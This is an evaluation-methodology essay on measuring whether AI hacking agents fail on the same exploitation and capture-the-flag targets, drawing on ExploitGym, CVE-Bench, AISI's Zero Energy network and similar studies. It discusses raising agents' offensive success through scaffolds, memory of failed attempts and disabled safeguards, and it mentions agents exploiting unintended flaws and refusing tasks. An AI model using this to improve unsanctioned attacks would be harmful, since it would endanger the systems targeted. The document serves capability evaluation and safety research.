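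An evaluator needs at least two trials per target to measure how similar two agents are, because chance variation lowers the measured similarity. In the example with easy and hard targets, A and B have identical failure rates on every target, but phi is only 0.64 with one trial each. Two trials of agent A would also give 0.64, so B is as similar to A as A is to itself. With five trials per target, the correlation between their observed failure rates would be about 0.90. Beyond that, adding targets usually helps more than adding trials.

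An evaluator with only two agents cannot separate shared difficulty from shared weakness, however many trials they run, because both produce the same covariance. The evaluator needs a separate measure of how hard each target is, from other agents or from people. Littlewood and colleagues note that estimating the difficulty of a single input would take many independently written programs. Ten other agents give only a rough measure, since a target that defeats half of all agents could easily defeat between two and eight of those ten.

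That is still enough to sort the targets into an easy group and a hard group and check for joint failure within each. Nogueira and colleagues analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately for a similar reason. They calculate the expected number of shared failures as

F_A × F_B / T,

where F_A and F_B are the numbers of tests that each program fails and T is the total number of tests.

Suppose most of the other agents succeed on 50 of 100 targets, and A and B each always fail on 10 of those 50. By chance, A and B would share two of these failures on average, and there would be a less than 2% chance of sharing five or more. If they share eight, difficulty is a poor explanation, because most other agents succeed on these targets. If they share about two, and the overlap among the hard targets is also close to the expected number, difficulty explains most of the joint failure. With only 20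 easy targets and four failures each, A and B would have to share at least three for the overlap to be convincing.

A reasonable minimum for finding a large shared weakness is therefore about 100 targets, with five trials per target by each of the two agents under study and one by each of ten other agents. That is 2,000 trials, which would cost about $20,000 at the average of $10 that AISI reported for its long attempts.

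Even then, the split between difficulty and weakness depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of AI models that screen other agents' actions for safety, found that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the association, depending on the measure and on what counted as a miss. The choice of the other agents also matters, because if they all run on similar models, a weakness they share will look like difficulty. Measuring difficulty by the time human experts need for each target avoids this problem, although a target that takes a person a long time is not always hard for a model.

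## The evidence that agents fail on the same targets

Few studies publish enough detail to calculate the statistics in the previous section. Some name the targets that several agents failed on, and others give totals that readers can use to work out part of the overlap. The clearest example of agents failing on the same targets comes from one of the smallest studies.

### Thirty web challenges

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, from the Politecnico di Torino, used 30 web challenges from the XBOW benchmark. XBOW publishes no official solutions, so the researchers first solved all 30 by hand, which showed that every target was solvable.

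The researchers built three agents on OpenAI's GPT-5: a single loop, a version with an evaluator that could reject an action before it ran, and a version with both the evaluator and a planner. Each agent got the site's address, a terminal and up to 50 steps, and made three attempts at every challenge. They also ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, but only once per challenge. All four systems solved 19 of the 30 challenges.

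| GPT-5 agent | Solved in all three runs | Solved in one or two | Never solved | Success per trial | Never solved, if all targets were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 12 | 7 | 11 | 50% | 4 |
| With evaluator | 14 | 5 | 11 | 56% | 3 |
| With evaluator and planner | 16 | 3 | 11 | 59% | 2 |

The last column is calculated from the success rates. At 50% per trial, an agent facing 30 equally hard targets would fail all three trials on about four of them (30 × 0.5³). The single loop failed all three on 11, and the probability of 11 or more would be below one in a thousand if the targets were equally hard. Adding structure raised the number of targets solved in every trial from 12 to 16, but the number never solved stayed at 11.

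All four systems failed 11 challenges, and at least 10 of those were the same for every system. The paper compares the planner version with Claude Code by category and finds that they fail in almost the same ones, but the more exact count can be worked out from its text. Seven of the planner version's failures involved flaws that neither the team's agents nor Claude Code recognised, and three more needed a browser, which none of the systems had. If failures were random, two agents that each failed 11 of the 30 challenges would share about four (11 × 11 / 30).

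The challenges' official difficulty ratings explain this overlap poorly. The set's only "blind" database attack, in which the site never displays the stolen data directly, is rated "easy" but was among the failures. However, these are purpose-built challenges, not real CVEs, and several of the 14 categories contain only one challenge, so failing in the same category can mean failing on a single challenge.

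Another weakness is that Claude Code had only one run, and a single failure is weak evidence about any one target. The 11 targets together are more informative. Claude Code solved at most one of them, which puts its average success rate on the group below about 36%. The headline comparison is also unfair to Claude Code, because it counts any success in three attempts for the GPT-5 agents. In an average single run, the GPT-5 agents solved only 15 to 18 challenges.

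The paper concludes that the common ceiling suggests fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. That seems too strong, because a browser might have been enough to solve three of the 11 failed challenges, and only two strong models were tested. The single loop with the older GPT-4.1 solved nine challenges, so changing the model had already removed at least ten failures.

### What each agent solved alone in ExploitGym

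*ExploitGym* has much better targets for this purpose but a much weaker design. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary application programs, 185 in the V8 browser engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn these into a working exploit. In the main test, each of seven model-scaffold pairs had one two-hour attempt per target, with standard defences switched off. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 targets, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. The other four pairs each solved between 4 and 15.

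The paper reports that 56 targets fell only to Mythos Preview and 26 only to GPT-5.5, while 91 fell to both. These numbers don't add up to the two totals because "only" excludes the five weaker agents as well. Mythos Preview also solved ten targets that a weaker agent solved but GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved three that a weaker agent solved but Mythos Preview did not. Adding these back gives the full comparison:

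| | GPT-5.5 succeeded | GPT-5.5 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview succeeded | 91 | 66 | 157 |
| Mythos Preview failed | 29 | 712 | 741 |
| Total | 120 | 778 | 898 |

If the two agents' results were independent, both would have succeeded on about 21 targets. Both actually succeeded on 91. The odds ratio is about 34 and phi is 0.60, so the association is strong but far from complete.

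The paper emphasises the differences between the models, and suggests that they use different strategies and that running several agents would cover more targets. But each model had only one attempt per target, so some of the differences must be luck. Mythos Preview solved 76% of the targets that GPT-5.5 solved. If it had a 76% chance of solving each of them, it would have missed 29 by chance alone, and a second run would have recovered most of those. In the kernel experiment by Pu and colleagues, two runs of the same agent gave different results for 18 of the 63 flaws it triggered at least once.

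The kernel results are harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel targets and Mythos Preview 12, although Mythos Preview was well ahead on the other two types. At least ten of the 29 targets that GPT-5.5 solved and Mythos Preview didn't were therefore in the kernel. The researchers later reran each agent's successes with standard defences on, and GPT-5.5 again solved more kernel targets (8 to 3) and fewer of the others (13 to 42). The two agents seem to have different strengths, although the second comparison isn't independent of the first, because each agent retried only targets it had already solved.

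The seven agents together solved 190 targets. Mythos Preview solved 157 of these, GPT-5.5 added another 29, and the five weaker agents added only four. Those five solved 61 targets between them, but 57 of the 61 were also solved by Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

That leaves 708 targets, or 79%, on which every agent failed. This is by far the largest set of shared failures in the exploitation literature, but it is weak evidence of shared blind spots. *ExploitGym* has no reference exploit for many of its targets and acknowledges that some may be impossible to exploit. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. Agents also failed some targets because they broke in through the wrong flaw. GPT-5.5 captured the flag on 210 targets, but 90 of those exploits didn't use the intended vulnerability and earned no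 credit.

The time limit explains some of the remaining failures. When Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had six hours per target, the number of targets solved by at least one agent in any run rose from 190 to 239. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, so Mythos Preview must have solved nearly all of the 49 additional targets.

### Small sets with repeated runs

For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular built ten challenges modelled on real break-ins and had a human tester solve them all first. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then attempted them in Irregular's scaffold. All three solved the same nine and failed the tenth in every run.

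The tenth challenge required the agent to find login details in the history of public code repositories. The agents kept attacking the site directly and never looked there, while the human tester recognised the dead end and tried something else. This is close to the definition of a shared blind spot, since the target worked and the transcripts show that the agents all missed the same step. But the three models shared a scaffold, so its prompt or tools may have led them all to the same approach. The write-up doesn't give the number of runs per challenge, and a single target can't show how common such failures are.

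On three of the nine solved challenges, the agents found the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs. A single run of each model would probably have produced three different lists of failures and made the models look more complementary than they were. The results also depended on the setup, since the agents did not find all nine flags when they had to search the whole domain that hosted the challenges.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's models. Each model had eight attempts at each of 12 flawed blockchain programs whose real exploits became public after the models' training cutoffs. Mythos Preview exploited all 12. Every other model failed all eight attempts on Makina, and the only other model to exploit Truebit was Claude Opus 4.7. When a model fails all eight attempts on a program, the 95% upper confidence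 limit on its success rate there is 31%.

These models all come from one developer, so their shared failures are less surprising than failures shared between companies would be. Still, the result shows how much one target can affect the total stolen. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues say this is largely because it was the only model to exploit every program.

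Liu and colleagues found that, on real CVEs in web software, agents handled flaws in simple software libraries well but consistently failed on services with several components and a login. This is evidence that agents struggle with the same type of target, but it doesn't establish that they fail on the same individual targets. Two agents could both do badly on such services and still succeed on different ones, so measuring the overlap requires counting the targets that both fail on.

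### Agents that solve different targets

The best data on how agents complement one another come from repairing vulnerabilities, not exploiting them. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 agents could find and fix flaws planted in real software projects. Each agent had four attempts at each of 250 tasks, and a reference patch showed that every task was solvable. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 tasks at least once, Muse Wonder 197 and Gemini 4 Argon 193. All three had only 159 solved tasks in common, but at least one of them solved 226, which is 28 more than Opus 5.5 alone.

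Some of that gain comes from having 12 attempts instead of four. A Beta distribution fitted to Opus 5.5's published results suggests that eight more attempts by Opus alone would have solved roughly 16 new tasks. By that rough estimate, slightly less than half of the gain came from using different agents.

The same data also show that agents can complement one another and still fail together far more often than chance predicts. The three leading agents all failed on 24 tasks, while independent failures would give two or three. The other eight agents together solved only four of those 24, and the remaining 20 each went unsolved in 44 attempts. In the comparison between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, Opus solved 33 tasks that Astra never did, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did, but both failed on 35, when chance predicts 14.

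Agents that use the same model can repair different vulnerabilities when they start with different information. *ExploreRepair* (2026) gave three agents different kinds of evidence about 169 known vulnerabilities. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best agent repaired 59.8% and the three together repaired 72.2%. With another model, the three together repaired only 4.7 percentage points more than the best agent.

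Two older studies of repair appear to disagree about how much pooling the patches of several models helps. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) found that 13 models and agents together repaired 98 CVEs, while the best one alone repaired 53. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 vulnerabilities, found only two that exactly one model could patch, and concluded that pooling would add little.

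That count doesn't support the second conclusion. A vulnerability that the best of the 14 models misses may well have been patched by two or three others, so it isn't unique to any of them, but pooling the models would still add it to the total. *PATCHEVAL* reports the useful comparison, between the best model and all the models together. Pooling gains 45 CVEs there, but that is probably partly luck, because 13 systems get 13 attempts at each CVE rather than one.

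These results may understate how much pooling would help an attacker. Someone who collects patches from several agents still has to work out which ones are correct, and *ExploreRepair* treats this as a separate problem. An attacker can run each exploit to see whether it works.

### Shared failures that later agents removed

New scores on several benchmarks provide evidence, most of which so far suggests that the failures agents shared earlier were not permanent.

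| Benchmark | Earlier shared failures | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | At least 18 of 41 flaws on which no agent ran its own code | Astra scored 100% |
| CVE-Bench, without descriptions | At least 19 of 40 targets that four agents all failed | One agent solved 39 of 40 |
| ExploitGym | 659 of 898 targets unsolved in any run | GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293 of 869 |

On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code, counting tests both with and without nudges. No other model did so on any flaw in the standard scaffold. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* also reports two successes by GPT-5.5 in its developer's own scaffold. That left at least 18 flaws on which no agent had succeeded in repeated trials. Astra later scored 100%, so none of them is a shared failure any more, even if Astra remembered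 some of the exploits from its training.

The CVE-Bench figure comes from the comparison by Huang and colleagues. PenForge and the three older agents solved 12, 4, 4 and 1 of the 40 targets. Even with no overlap, they solved only 21 between them, so all four failed on at least 19. In November 2026, Wang, Guo and colleagues reported in *DoGNAVY-Exploit* that their agent solved 39 of the 40 in a single run without the descriptions, and all 40 with them. Given the same information as the four agents, it therefore solved at least 18 of the 19 targets that all four had failed on, unless the remaining faults in CVE-Bench's graders produced some of the successes.

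The scaffold mattered as well as the newer model. Wang and colleagues ran the same open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in three scaffolds. Without descriptions, it solved 20 targets in a simple loop, 26 in the general coding agent OpenCode, and 39 in their own scaffold, which explores up to three routes in parallel and supplies expert knowledge at each stage. GLM-5.2 could therefore solve at least 19 of the 20 targets it failed in the simple loop. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, the researchers' scaffold solved 39 within eight hours and the last one when the limit was raised to ten.

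Scores on ExploitGym have risen less. The current version has 869 targets, and Wang and colleagues list public results in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293 and Claude Mythos 5 solved 247, with six hours per target. The agents in the original study solved 239 targets between them, so at least 54 of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes must be on targets that none of those agents had solved.

It still fails on 576 targets, or about two-thirds. The two totals don't show how many of these Claude Mythos 5 can solve. The number of targets both fail on could be anywhere from 329, if their successes don't overlap at all, to 576, if they overlap as much as possible. Nobody has shown how many of the remaining targets are exploitable.

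On Irregular's FrontierCyber, models have improved rapidly on some targets and not at all on others. According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so Astra must have solved at least 52 that Sol failed. Neither model has solved any of the Elite challenges. No one seems to have published reruns of the Torino challenges or the ten from Wiz and Irregular with late-2026 models. The agents that failed 11 challenges in Torino and one at Wiz and Irregular were from 2025, so those results may no longer hold.

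### The missing per-target data

Testing whether different agents fail on the same targets requires separate results for each target, agents that run on different models, and several trials. Studies of exploitation usually lack at least one of these.

| Study | Targets | Agents compared | Trials per agent and target | What it reports about overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* | 30 web challenges | Three on GPT-5, one on GPT-4.1, plus Claude Code | Three, but one for Claude Code | Shared categories and some shared failures |
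| *ExploitGym*, main test | 898 real flaws | Seven | One | Overlap between the top two agents and the rest |
| Wiz Research and Irregular | 10 web challenges | Three | Several | The result for each challenge |
| Cheng and colleagues, blockchain test | 12 real flaws | Anthropic models | Eight | Two targets that most models failed |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (repair) | 250 planted flaws | Eleven | Four | Every attempt on 100 of the tasks |

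Only the last study has released everything needed to measure joint failure properly, and it tests repair rather than exploitation. Its public data give the outcome of each of 4,400 attempts. The Torino team, which studied exploitation, has released its agents' traces, which should let others check the count of 10 or 11 shared failures. However, its repeated trials cover only two models, both from OpenAI.

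ExploitBench, with nine models and three trials per flaw, comes closest to the right design, but its published summaries mostly give totals. Without nudges, for example, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12. These totals don't show how many flaws both models succeeded on.

It can be almost impossible to tell from total scores how many failures models share. In *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026), six models searched a single system with 40 vulnerable web services. Each submitted between 5 and 11 correct flags, for a total of 43. Together they could have solved all 40 services, or only 11, in which case all six failed on the same 29. Rani and colleagues leave repeated runs to future work.

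Cost is a good reason not to repeat the largest tests. Wang and colleagues estimate that one run of GPT-5.6 Sol on all 869 ExploitGym tasks costs about $127,700, so five runs of that one agent would cost nearly $640,000. Smaller tests can be far cheaper. The Decoder puts the cost of GPT-5.5's 123 runs on ExploitBench in its developer's scaffold at about $3,075. Evaluators can publish the outcome of each run they have paid for at almost no extra cost.

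## Finding out why a target defeats every agent

Results for each target identify the ones that every agent failed on, but they don't explain the failures. To find the cause, an evaluator can work through five steps:

1. Confirm that the target works.
2. Set aside trials that a refusal, an outage or a crash spoiled, and rerun them.
3. Check whether the remaining trials ran out of budget.
4. Find the stage at which each agent stopped.
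5. Change one factor at a time and rerun the agents, with enough trials to tell an effect from luck.

The early steps take little effort, and the later ones depend on them. Studying where agents got stuck is pointless if nobody could exploit the target, and so is comparing two prompts when server errors ended half of the trials.

### Checking the target and the trials

The evaluator can test the target, the setup and the grader together by running the reference exploit from the agent's machine, with the agent's tools and access, and scoring the result with the grader.

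Refusals and outages are easy to confuse. Erdem's harness, for example, recorded server errors as refusals. Crashed trials can also distort a comparison. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) planned 276 trials to test whether a hint helped an agent. A fault in the test software crashed seven trials, five of them in the group that received a message without the hint. Counting the crashes as failures would have exaggerated the hint's effect. The researchers excluded those trials and confirmed that their conclusion would hold whatever the missing results had been.

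To check whether the budget was too small, the evaluator can look at how each trial ended and whether the capability curve (the score at each budget) was still rising. But a trial can also reach its limit because the agent never started work, and only the transcript shows that.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the log of one trial and contains the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and their output. AISI researchers first read a sample of transcripts from failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything that looked like a fault. They then measured simple properties of all 6,390 transcripts, such as length and how often the agent used each tool. Finally, they searched for particular phrases and had another language model check individual messages for statements such as "the task can't be solved".

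The worst problem was visible in the length of the transcripts. About 30% of one agent's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. The model typically submitted these refusals as flags, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Those attempts ended only when they reached a limit, so an evaluator who looked just at how they ended would have concluded that the budget was too small.

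AISI also examined ten tasks that none of the nine models had solved. The agent that kept refusing barely used the command line or Python on seven of them. Three other agents wrote longer and longer messages as the task went on and stopped using their tools. The newest model from each of the two developers rarely refused or gave up on these tasks, but still failed. The agents therefore failed on the same tasks for at least three different reasons.

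The best evidence that these ten tasks were hard is that the two newest models kept working on them and still failed. This evidence is imperfect, because one of the two often triggered its provider's policy detector elsewhere in the study. AISI says it is unclear whether the agents would have solved more tasks without the refusals and tool problems. Finding out would have required fixing those problems and rerunning the trials.

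Automatic checks make this analysis affordable. AISI paid about £30 to check 90 failed transcripts for one statement. The checks worked better on single messages than on whole transcripts, but AISI validated them only by looking at some of the results. It later recommended comparing a subset of results with human judgements, using several people where the judgement is subjective. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, describes a similar process of testing and revising each check until it works reliably.

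### Where two agents stopped

After excluding spoiled trials, the evaluator can look for the stage where each agent stopped. *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a 2026 conference poster by Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, did this for 28 capture-the-flag challenges about memory-corruption flaws, which let an attacker damage the contents of a program's memory. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex CLI (with GPT-5.3) had up to three attempts at each challenge, with an hour per attempt. The challenges came from competitions held after both models' training cutoffs.

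Two specialists with at least five years' experience separately read the log of each failed run and identified the last stage the agent completed. The table gives the number of challenges on which each agent completed a stage in at least one run.

| Stage | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Confirmed that it was real | 26 | 26 |
| Learned where things are stored in memory ("address leak") | 15 | 18 |
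| Gained controlled access to memory | 12 | 19 |
| Captured the flag | 11 | 16 |

Claude Code and Codex CLI nearly always found the flaw, but both got stuck most often at the address leak. Claude Code confirmed the flaw but never completed the leak on 11 of the 17 challenges it failed, and Codex CLI did the same on eight of its 12. An agent can reach a later stage without completing an earlier one, since Codex CLI reached the fourth stage on one more challenge than the third. According to Fujiwara and colleagues, agents often tried to go straight from the flaw to the final goal and skip the stages in between.

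The poster doesn't report how many challenges defeated both agents, but the results by category imply between 8 and 12. With 17 and 12 failures out of 28 challenges, the agents would have shared about seven if their failures were independent. The overlap is therefore a fairly weak sign that the agents tend to fail on the same targets. They were more clearly similar in the stage at which they stopped.

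When the researchers doubled the time limit for the unsolved challenges, Claude Code's total rose from 11 to 16 and Codex CLI's from 16 to 23. Codex CLI then had five failures left, so the two agents shared at most five, at least three fewer than before. Some of the gain may be luck, because the agents also got fresh attempts.

Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that randomising the layout of memory, which makes this stage necessary, remains an effective barrier even when agents have more time. That conclusion seems too strong, because one of the agents solved 23 of 28 challenges with two hours per attempt.

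### Testing a suspected cause

A transcript can suggest why an agent stopped, but testing that explanation requires another experiment. Shao and colleagues designed a task to test whether an agent could remember and reuse information. The agent has to find a value on one service, complete several other steps and then use the value to finish. The team confirmed that the task could be solved before any model tried it.

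Gemini 2.5 Flash finished only 5 of 15 runs. In nine of the ten failures it never found the value it needed to remember, so most of them were not the memory problem they had looked like. When it did find the value, it finished five runs out of six. The transcripts suggest that it kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring the websites.

In their first hint, the researchers reminded the agent of the value partway through the task. They learned almost nothing from this, because both runs got far enough to receive the message in only two of five pairs. They then moved the hint earlier and told the agent only which services were websites and which one was for remote login.

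They tested this hint on 92 new versions of the task. The agent attempted each version three times: once with the hint, once with a placebo message of the same length that contained no useful information, and once with no message. They included the placebo because any interruption might change what an agent does. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% with the placebo. It finished the task in 94% of runs with the hint and 64% with the placebo, so the hint had removed an obstacle.

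The same hint had the opposite effect on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, which found the value in 98.9% of runs with the placebo but only 79.1% with the hint. After finding it, the model finished just 36% of the time, compared with 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment does not explain these later failures. One possibility is the limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, which the team kept from the earlier test and which may have suited the newer model less well.

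These were artificial tasks rather than known vulnerabilities, but the results are a good reason to diagnose each agent separately. Two agents can fail on the same target for different reasons, and a hint that helps one may harm the other.

### How many reruns are enough

Suppose an agent fails all ten trials on a target, and the evaluator adds a tool and runs ten more. One success would prove that the agent can exploit the target with the tool, but not that the tool caused the success, because the agent might have succeeded in ten more trials without it.

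Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small sets of results. The agent would need at least five successes in the second ten trials for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the tool raised the success rate from zero to 30%, the agent would get that many only about 15% of the time. With 20 trials in each condition, five successes would still be enough, and the agent would get at least five about 76% of the time.

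The evaluator should run the old and new conditions side by side instead of relying on the original failures, because agents will have failed some targets every time through bad luck, and the provider's service may have changed since the first trials. If several targets seem to share an obstacle, the evaluator can test the same change on all of them, as Shao and colleagues did with their 92 versions, and needs fewer trials on each.

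### Missing tools or poor planning

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to sort agents' failures by cause. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They ran PentestGPT, an early system that some of them had developed, and four other systems on the 104 web challenges in XBOW, 13 practice machines and a simulated company network with five hosts. Two researchers then classified 200 failed runs, 40 from each system.

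| Main problem | Share of failed runs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% | Tools and knowledge |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% | Tools and knowledge |
| Forgot something it had found earlier | 18% | Planning |
| Committed too early to one approach | 16% | Planning |
| Explored too much and attacked too little | 12% | Planning |
| Completed separate steps but failed to combine them | 12% | Planning |

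Tools and knowledge account for 42% of the failures and planning for 58%, but the shares depend on the length of the task. Deng and colleagues attribute 68% of failures on web challenges, most of which take one to three steps, to tools and knowledge. They attribute 79% of failures on the company network, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps, to planning. They expect planning failures to persist however good the tools are.

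To check the classification, they gave PentestGPT the tool documentation and instructions it had lacked. It then completed 38% of the web challenges, up from 27%. This confirms that some failures came from missing information about tools, although luck could explain part of the gain of 11 or 12 challenges.

The gain is also much smaller than the classification suggests. PentestGPT had failed 73% of the web challenges, so the documentation removed only about 15% of its failures. A fuller set of tools, which the team later built into a new version of the system, raised completion from 54% to 68%, removing about 30% of failures. Both reductions are far below the 68% suggested by the classification, likely because an agent that gets the tool it was missing often meets another obstacle. The classification describes how a run failed, which doesn't show whether the run would have succeeded without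 that problem.

For planning, Deng and colleagues built a scaffold that keeps estimating how hard each line of attack is. The estimate combines the number of steps remaining, the strength of the evidence, how full the model's context window is, and how often similar attempts have failed. The agent uses it to decide when to explore, when to attack and when to give up on an approach. The scaffold also stores important findings outside the context window so the agent doesn't lose them.

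The team reports that estimating difficulty reduced planning failures from 58% to 27% and left the rate of tool failures unchanged. With the best models, the full PentestGPT v2 took over four of the five hosts on the company network, while earlier systems running the same models took over at most two. Many of the planning failures that persisted when the tools improved therefore disappeared when the scaffold changed.

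If all the agents still fail after an evaluator has added every plausible tool, the cause may be the scaffolds rather than the models. The scaffolds may lack, for example, a reliable way to keep track of earlier findings.

### Repeating trials and learning from them

In an ordinary repeated trial, the agent starts again with no record of its earlier attempts, whereas a human attacker would remember what had gone wrong. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference such memory makes, using an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 36 challenges from InterCode-CTF. They had first removed ten tasks from the full set because nobody could solve them.

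With plain repetition, each attempt began from the same prompt. In the other version, the model read its latest failed attempt and the earlier revisions to the prompt, then wrote advice to itself for the next attempt. This took one extra call to the model per attempt and no outside help. The agent solved more challenges this way than with plain repetition, given the same number of attempts.

A single attempt with the basic agent succeeded 58% of the time. Within a budget of eight hours on one high-end processor, which cost less than $36, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40%, to above 81%. Part of that gain comes from having more attempts, so Wei and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of repetition better measures what learning added.

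Simply repeating attempts gave diminishing returns, and making them longer did not fix failures in which the agent got stuck repeating the same command. The researchers also trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at other challenges. Moderate training improved its results on the test set, but with more training its attempts became too similar to one another, so additional attempts helped less.

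Fujiwara and colleagues found a larger effect on harder targets. They chose eight of the hardest challenges in their set and gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts. The success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%, and the agents solved five more challenges. Choosing challenges the agents had failed would produce some improvement by itself, but hardly that much.

The logs contained only the agent's own work and the target's responses, so an agent that succeeded with the help of the logs already had the general knowledge it needed. It had failed before because it chose a bad strategy or didn't notice a mistake. An evaluator who ran only fresh trials could easily have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

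Whether an attacker could learn in this way depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish systems that an attacker can reset or copy from those that change after each attempt, for example by locking an account. If a known vulnerability is in software that anyone can download, an attacker can install a private copy and practise on it as often as necessary, so it is realistic to test agents by letting them learn from earlier failures.

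Attempts that build on one another need separate reporting because the usual formula for pass@k assumes independent trials. Five such attempts are one long trial with four restarts. A fair comparison would give a different group of trials the same total budget but no access to earlier logs.

### Changing the model on Zero Energy

Replacing the model is easy, but the result is hard to interpret because the new model may differ in knowledge, planning and tool use. A recent case is Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The agent starts with network access but no login details and has to gain administrative control of the research division's systems.

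AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Applying the calculation for a run of failures in reverse gives success rates under the same conditions of about 78% or higher for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 76% or higher for GPT-6 Astra.

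AISI planted no vulnerability or route for the agents to find in Zero Energy, so the test differs from an attack on a known vulnerability and had no reference exploit. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it couldn't have ruled out that the network was impossible to break into. The newer models succeeded, which showed that the network could be broken into, at least as AISI had set it up.

The setup was easier than AISI intended. According to Help Net Security, a configuration error in the network's router let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer systems. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the model began "from a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore don't show that either Astra model could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting positions.

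The error probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same network. It could still have contributed if only the newer models found the opening. An error that makes a target easier is harder to catch than one that breaks it, because nobody has a reason to look for a fault when the agents succeed.

An agent may also fail because its budget is too small. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup. Even the successful runs were long. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models always succeeded, so only time and cost show how much the newer one improved.

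AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no security team to respond to an attack. These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies, but they make the failures easier to diagnose because they rule out refusals and intervention by defenders as causes.

AISI reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. This casts some doubt on Deng and colleagues' claim that planning failures are largely the same whatever model an agent uses. Their own results gave the claim some support. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised PentestGPT's score on the web challenges from 27% to 42%, a larger gain than the documentation produced, but each of the five systems took over only one more host on the company network. However, a newer generation of models succeeded every time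 on Zero Energy, which is also a company network that requires a long attack. The claim may have been true of the models available to Deng and colleagues, but it no longer seems reliable as a general rule.

A stronger model doesn't remove every kind of failure. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In avoiding detection, the two models were almost equal, at 52% and 51%. An evaluator who expects the next model to solve all the remaining targets should first find out which skill each target requires.

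### Three explanations and their remedies

Once an evaluator has ruled out broken targets and spoiled trials, three plausible explanations remain for why every agent fails. The agents may have the same tools or prompt, their models may have learned from similar data, or the target may be hard. A different change should help in each case.

| Explanation | Change that should help | Change that should do little |
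|---|---|---|
| Same tools or prompt | A new tool, prompt or scaffold with the same models | Another model in the same setup |
| Similar training data | The missing fact, or a model trained on different or later data | More trials without new information |
| Plain difficulty | A larger budget, lessons from failed trials, or a stronger model | A model of similar strength from another company |

There is a strong case that agents fail on some targets because of the tools and prompts they share. Three of the failures in the Politecnico di Torino study involved challenges that needed a browser, which none of the agents had. Wang and colleagues' scaffold nearly doubled the number of CVE-Bench targets that GLM-5.2 exploited without descriptions. The scaffold supplied both expert knowledge and a better way of working, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

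Fujiwara and colleagues' two agents used different scaffolds, so a shared scaffold can't explain why both stalled at the address leak. Both agents received the same prompt, which recommended a workflow, and changing the prompt would be an easy way to test whether it contributed. Difficulty is the better explanation for most of the failures there, because extra time and the agents' own logs both helped, though neither added outside information.

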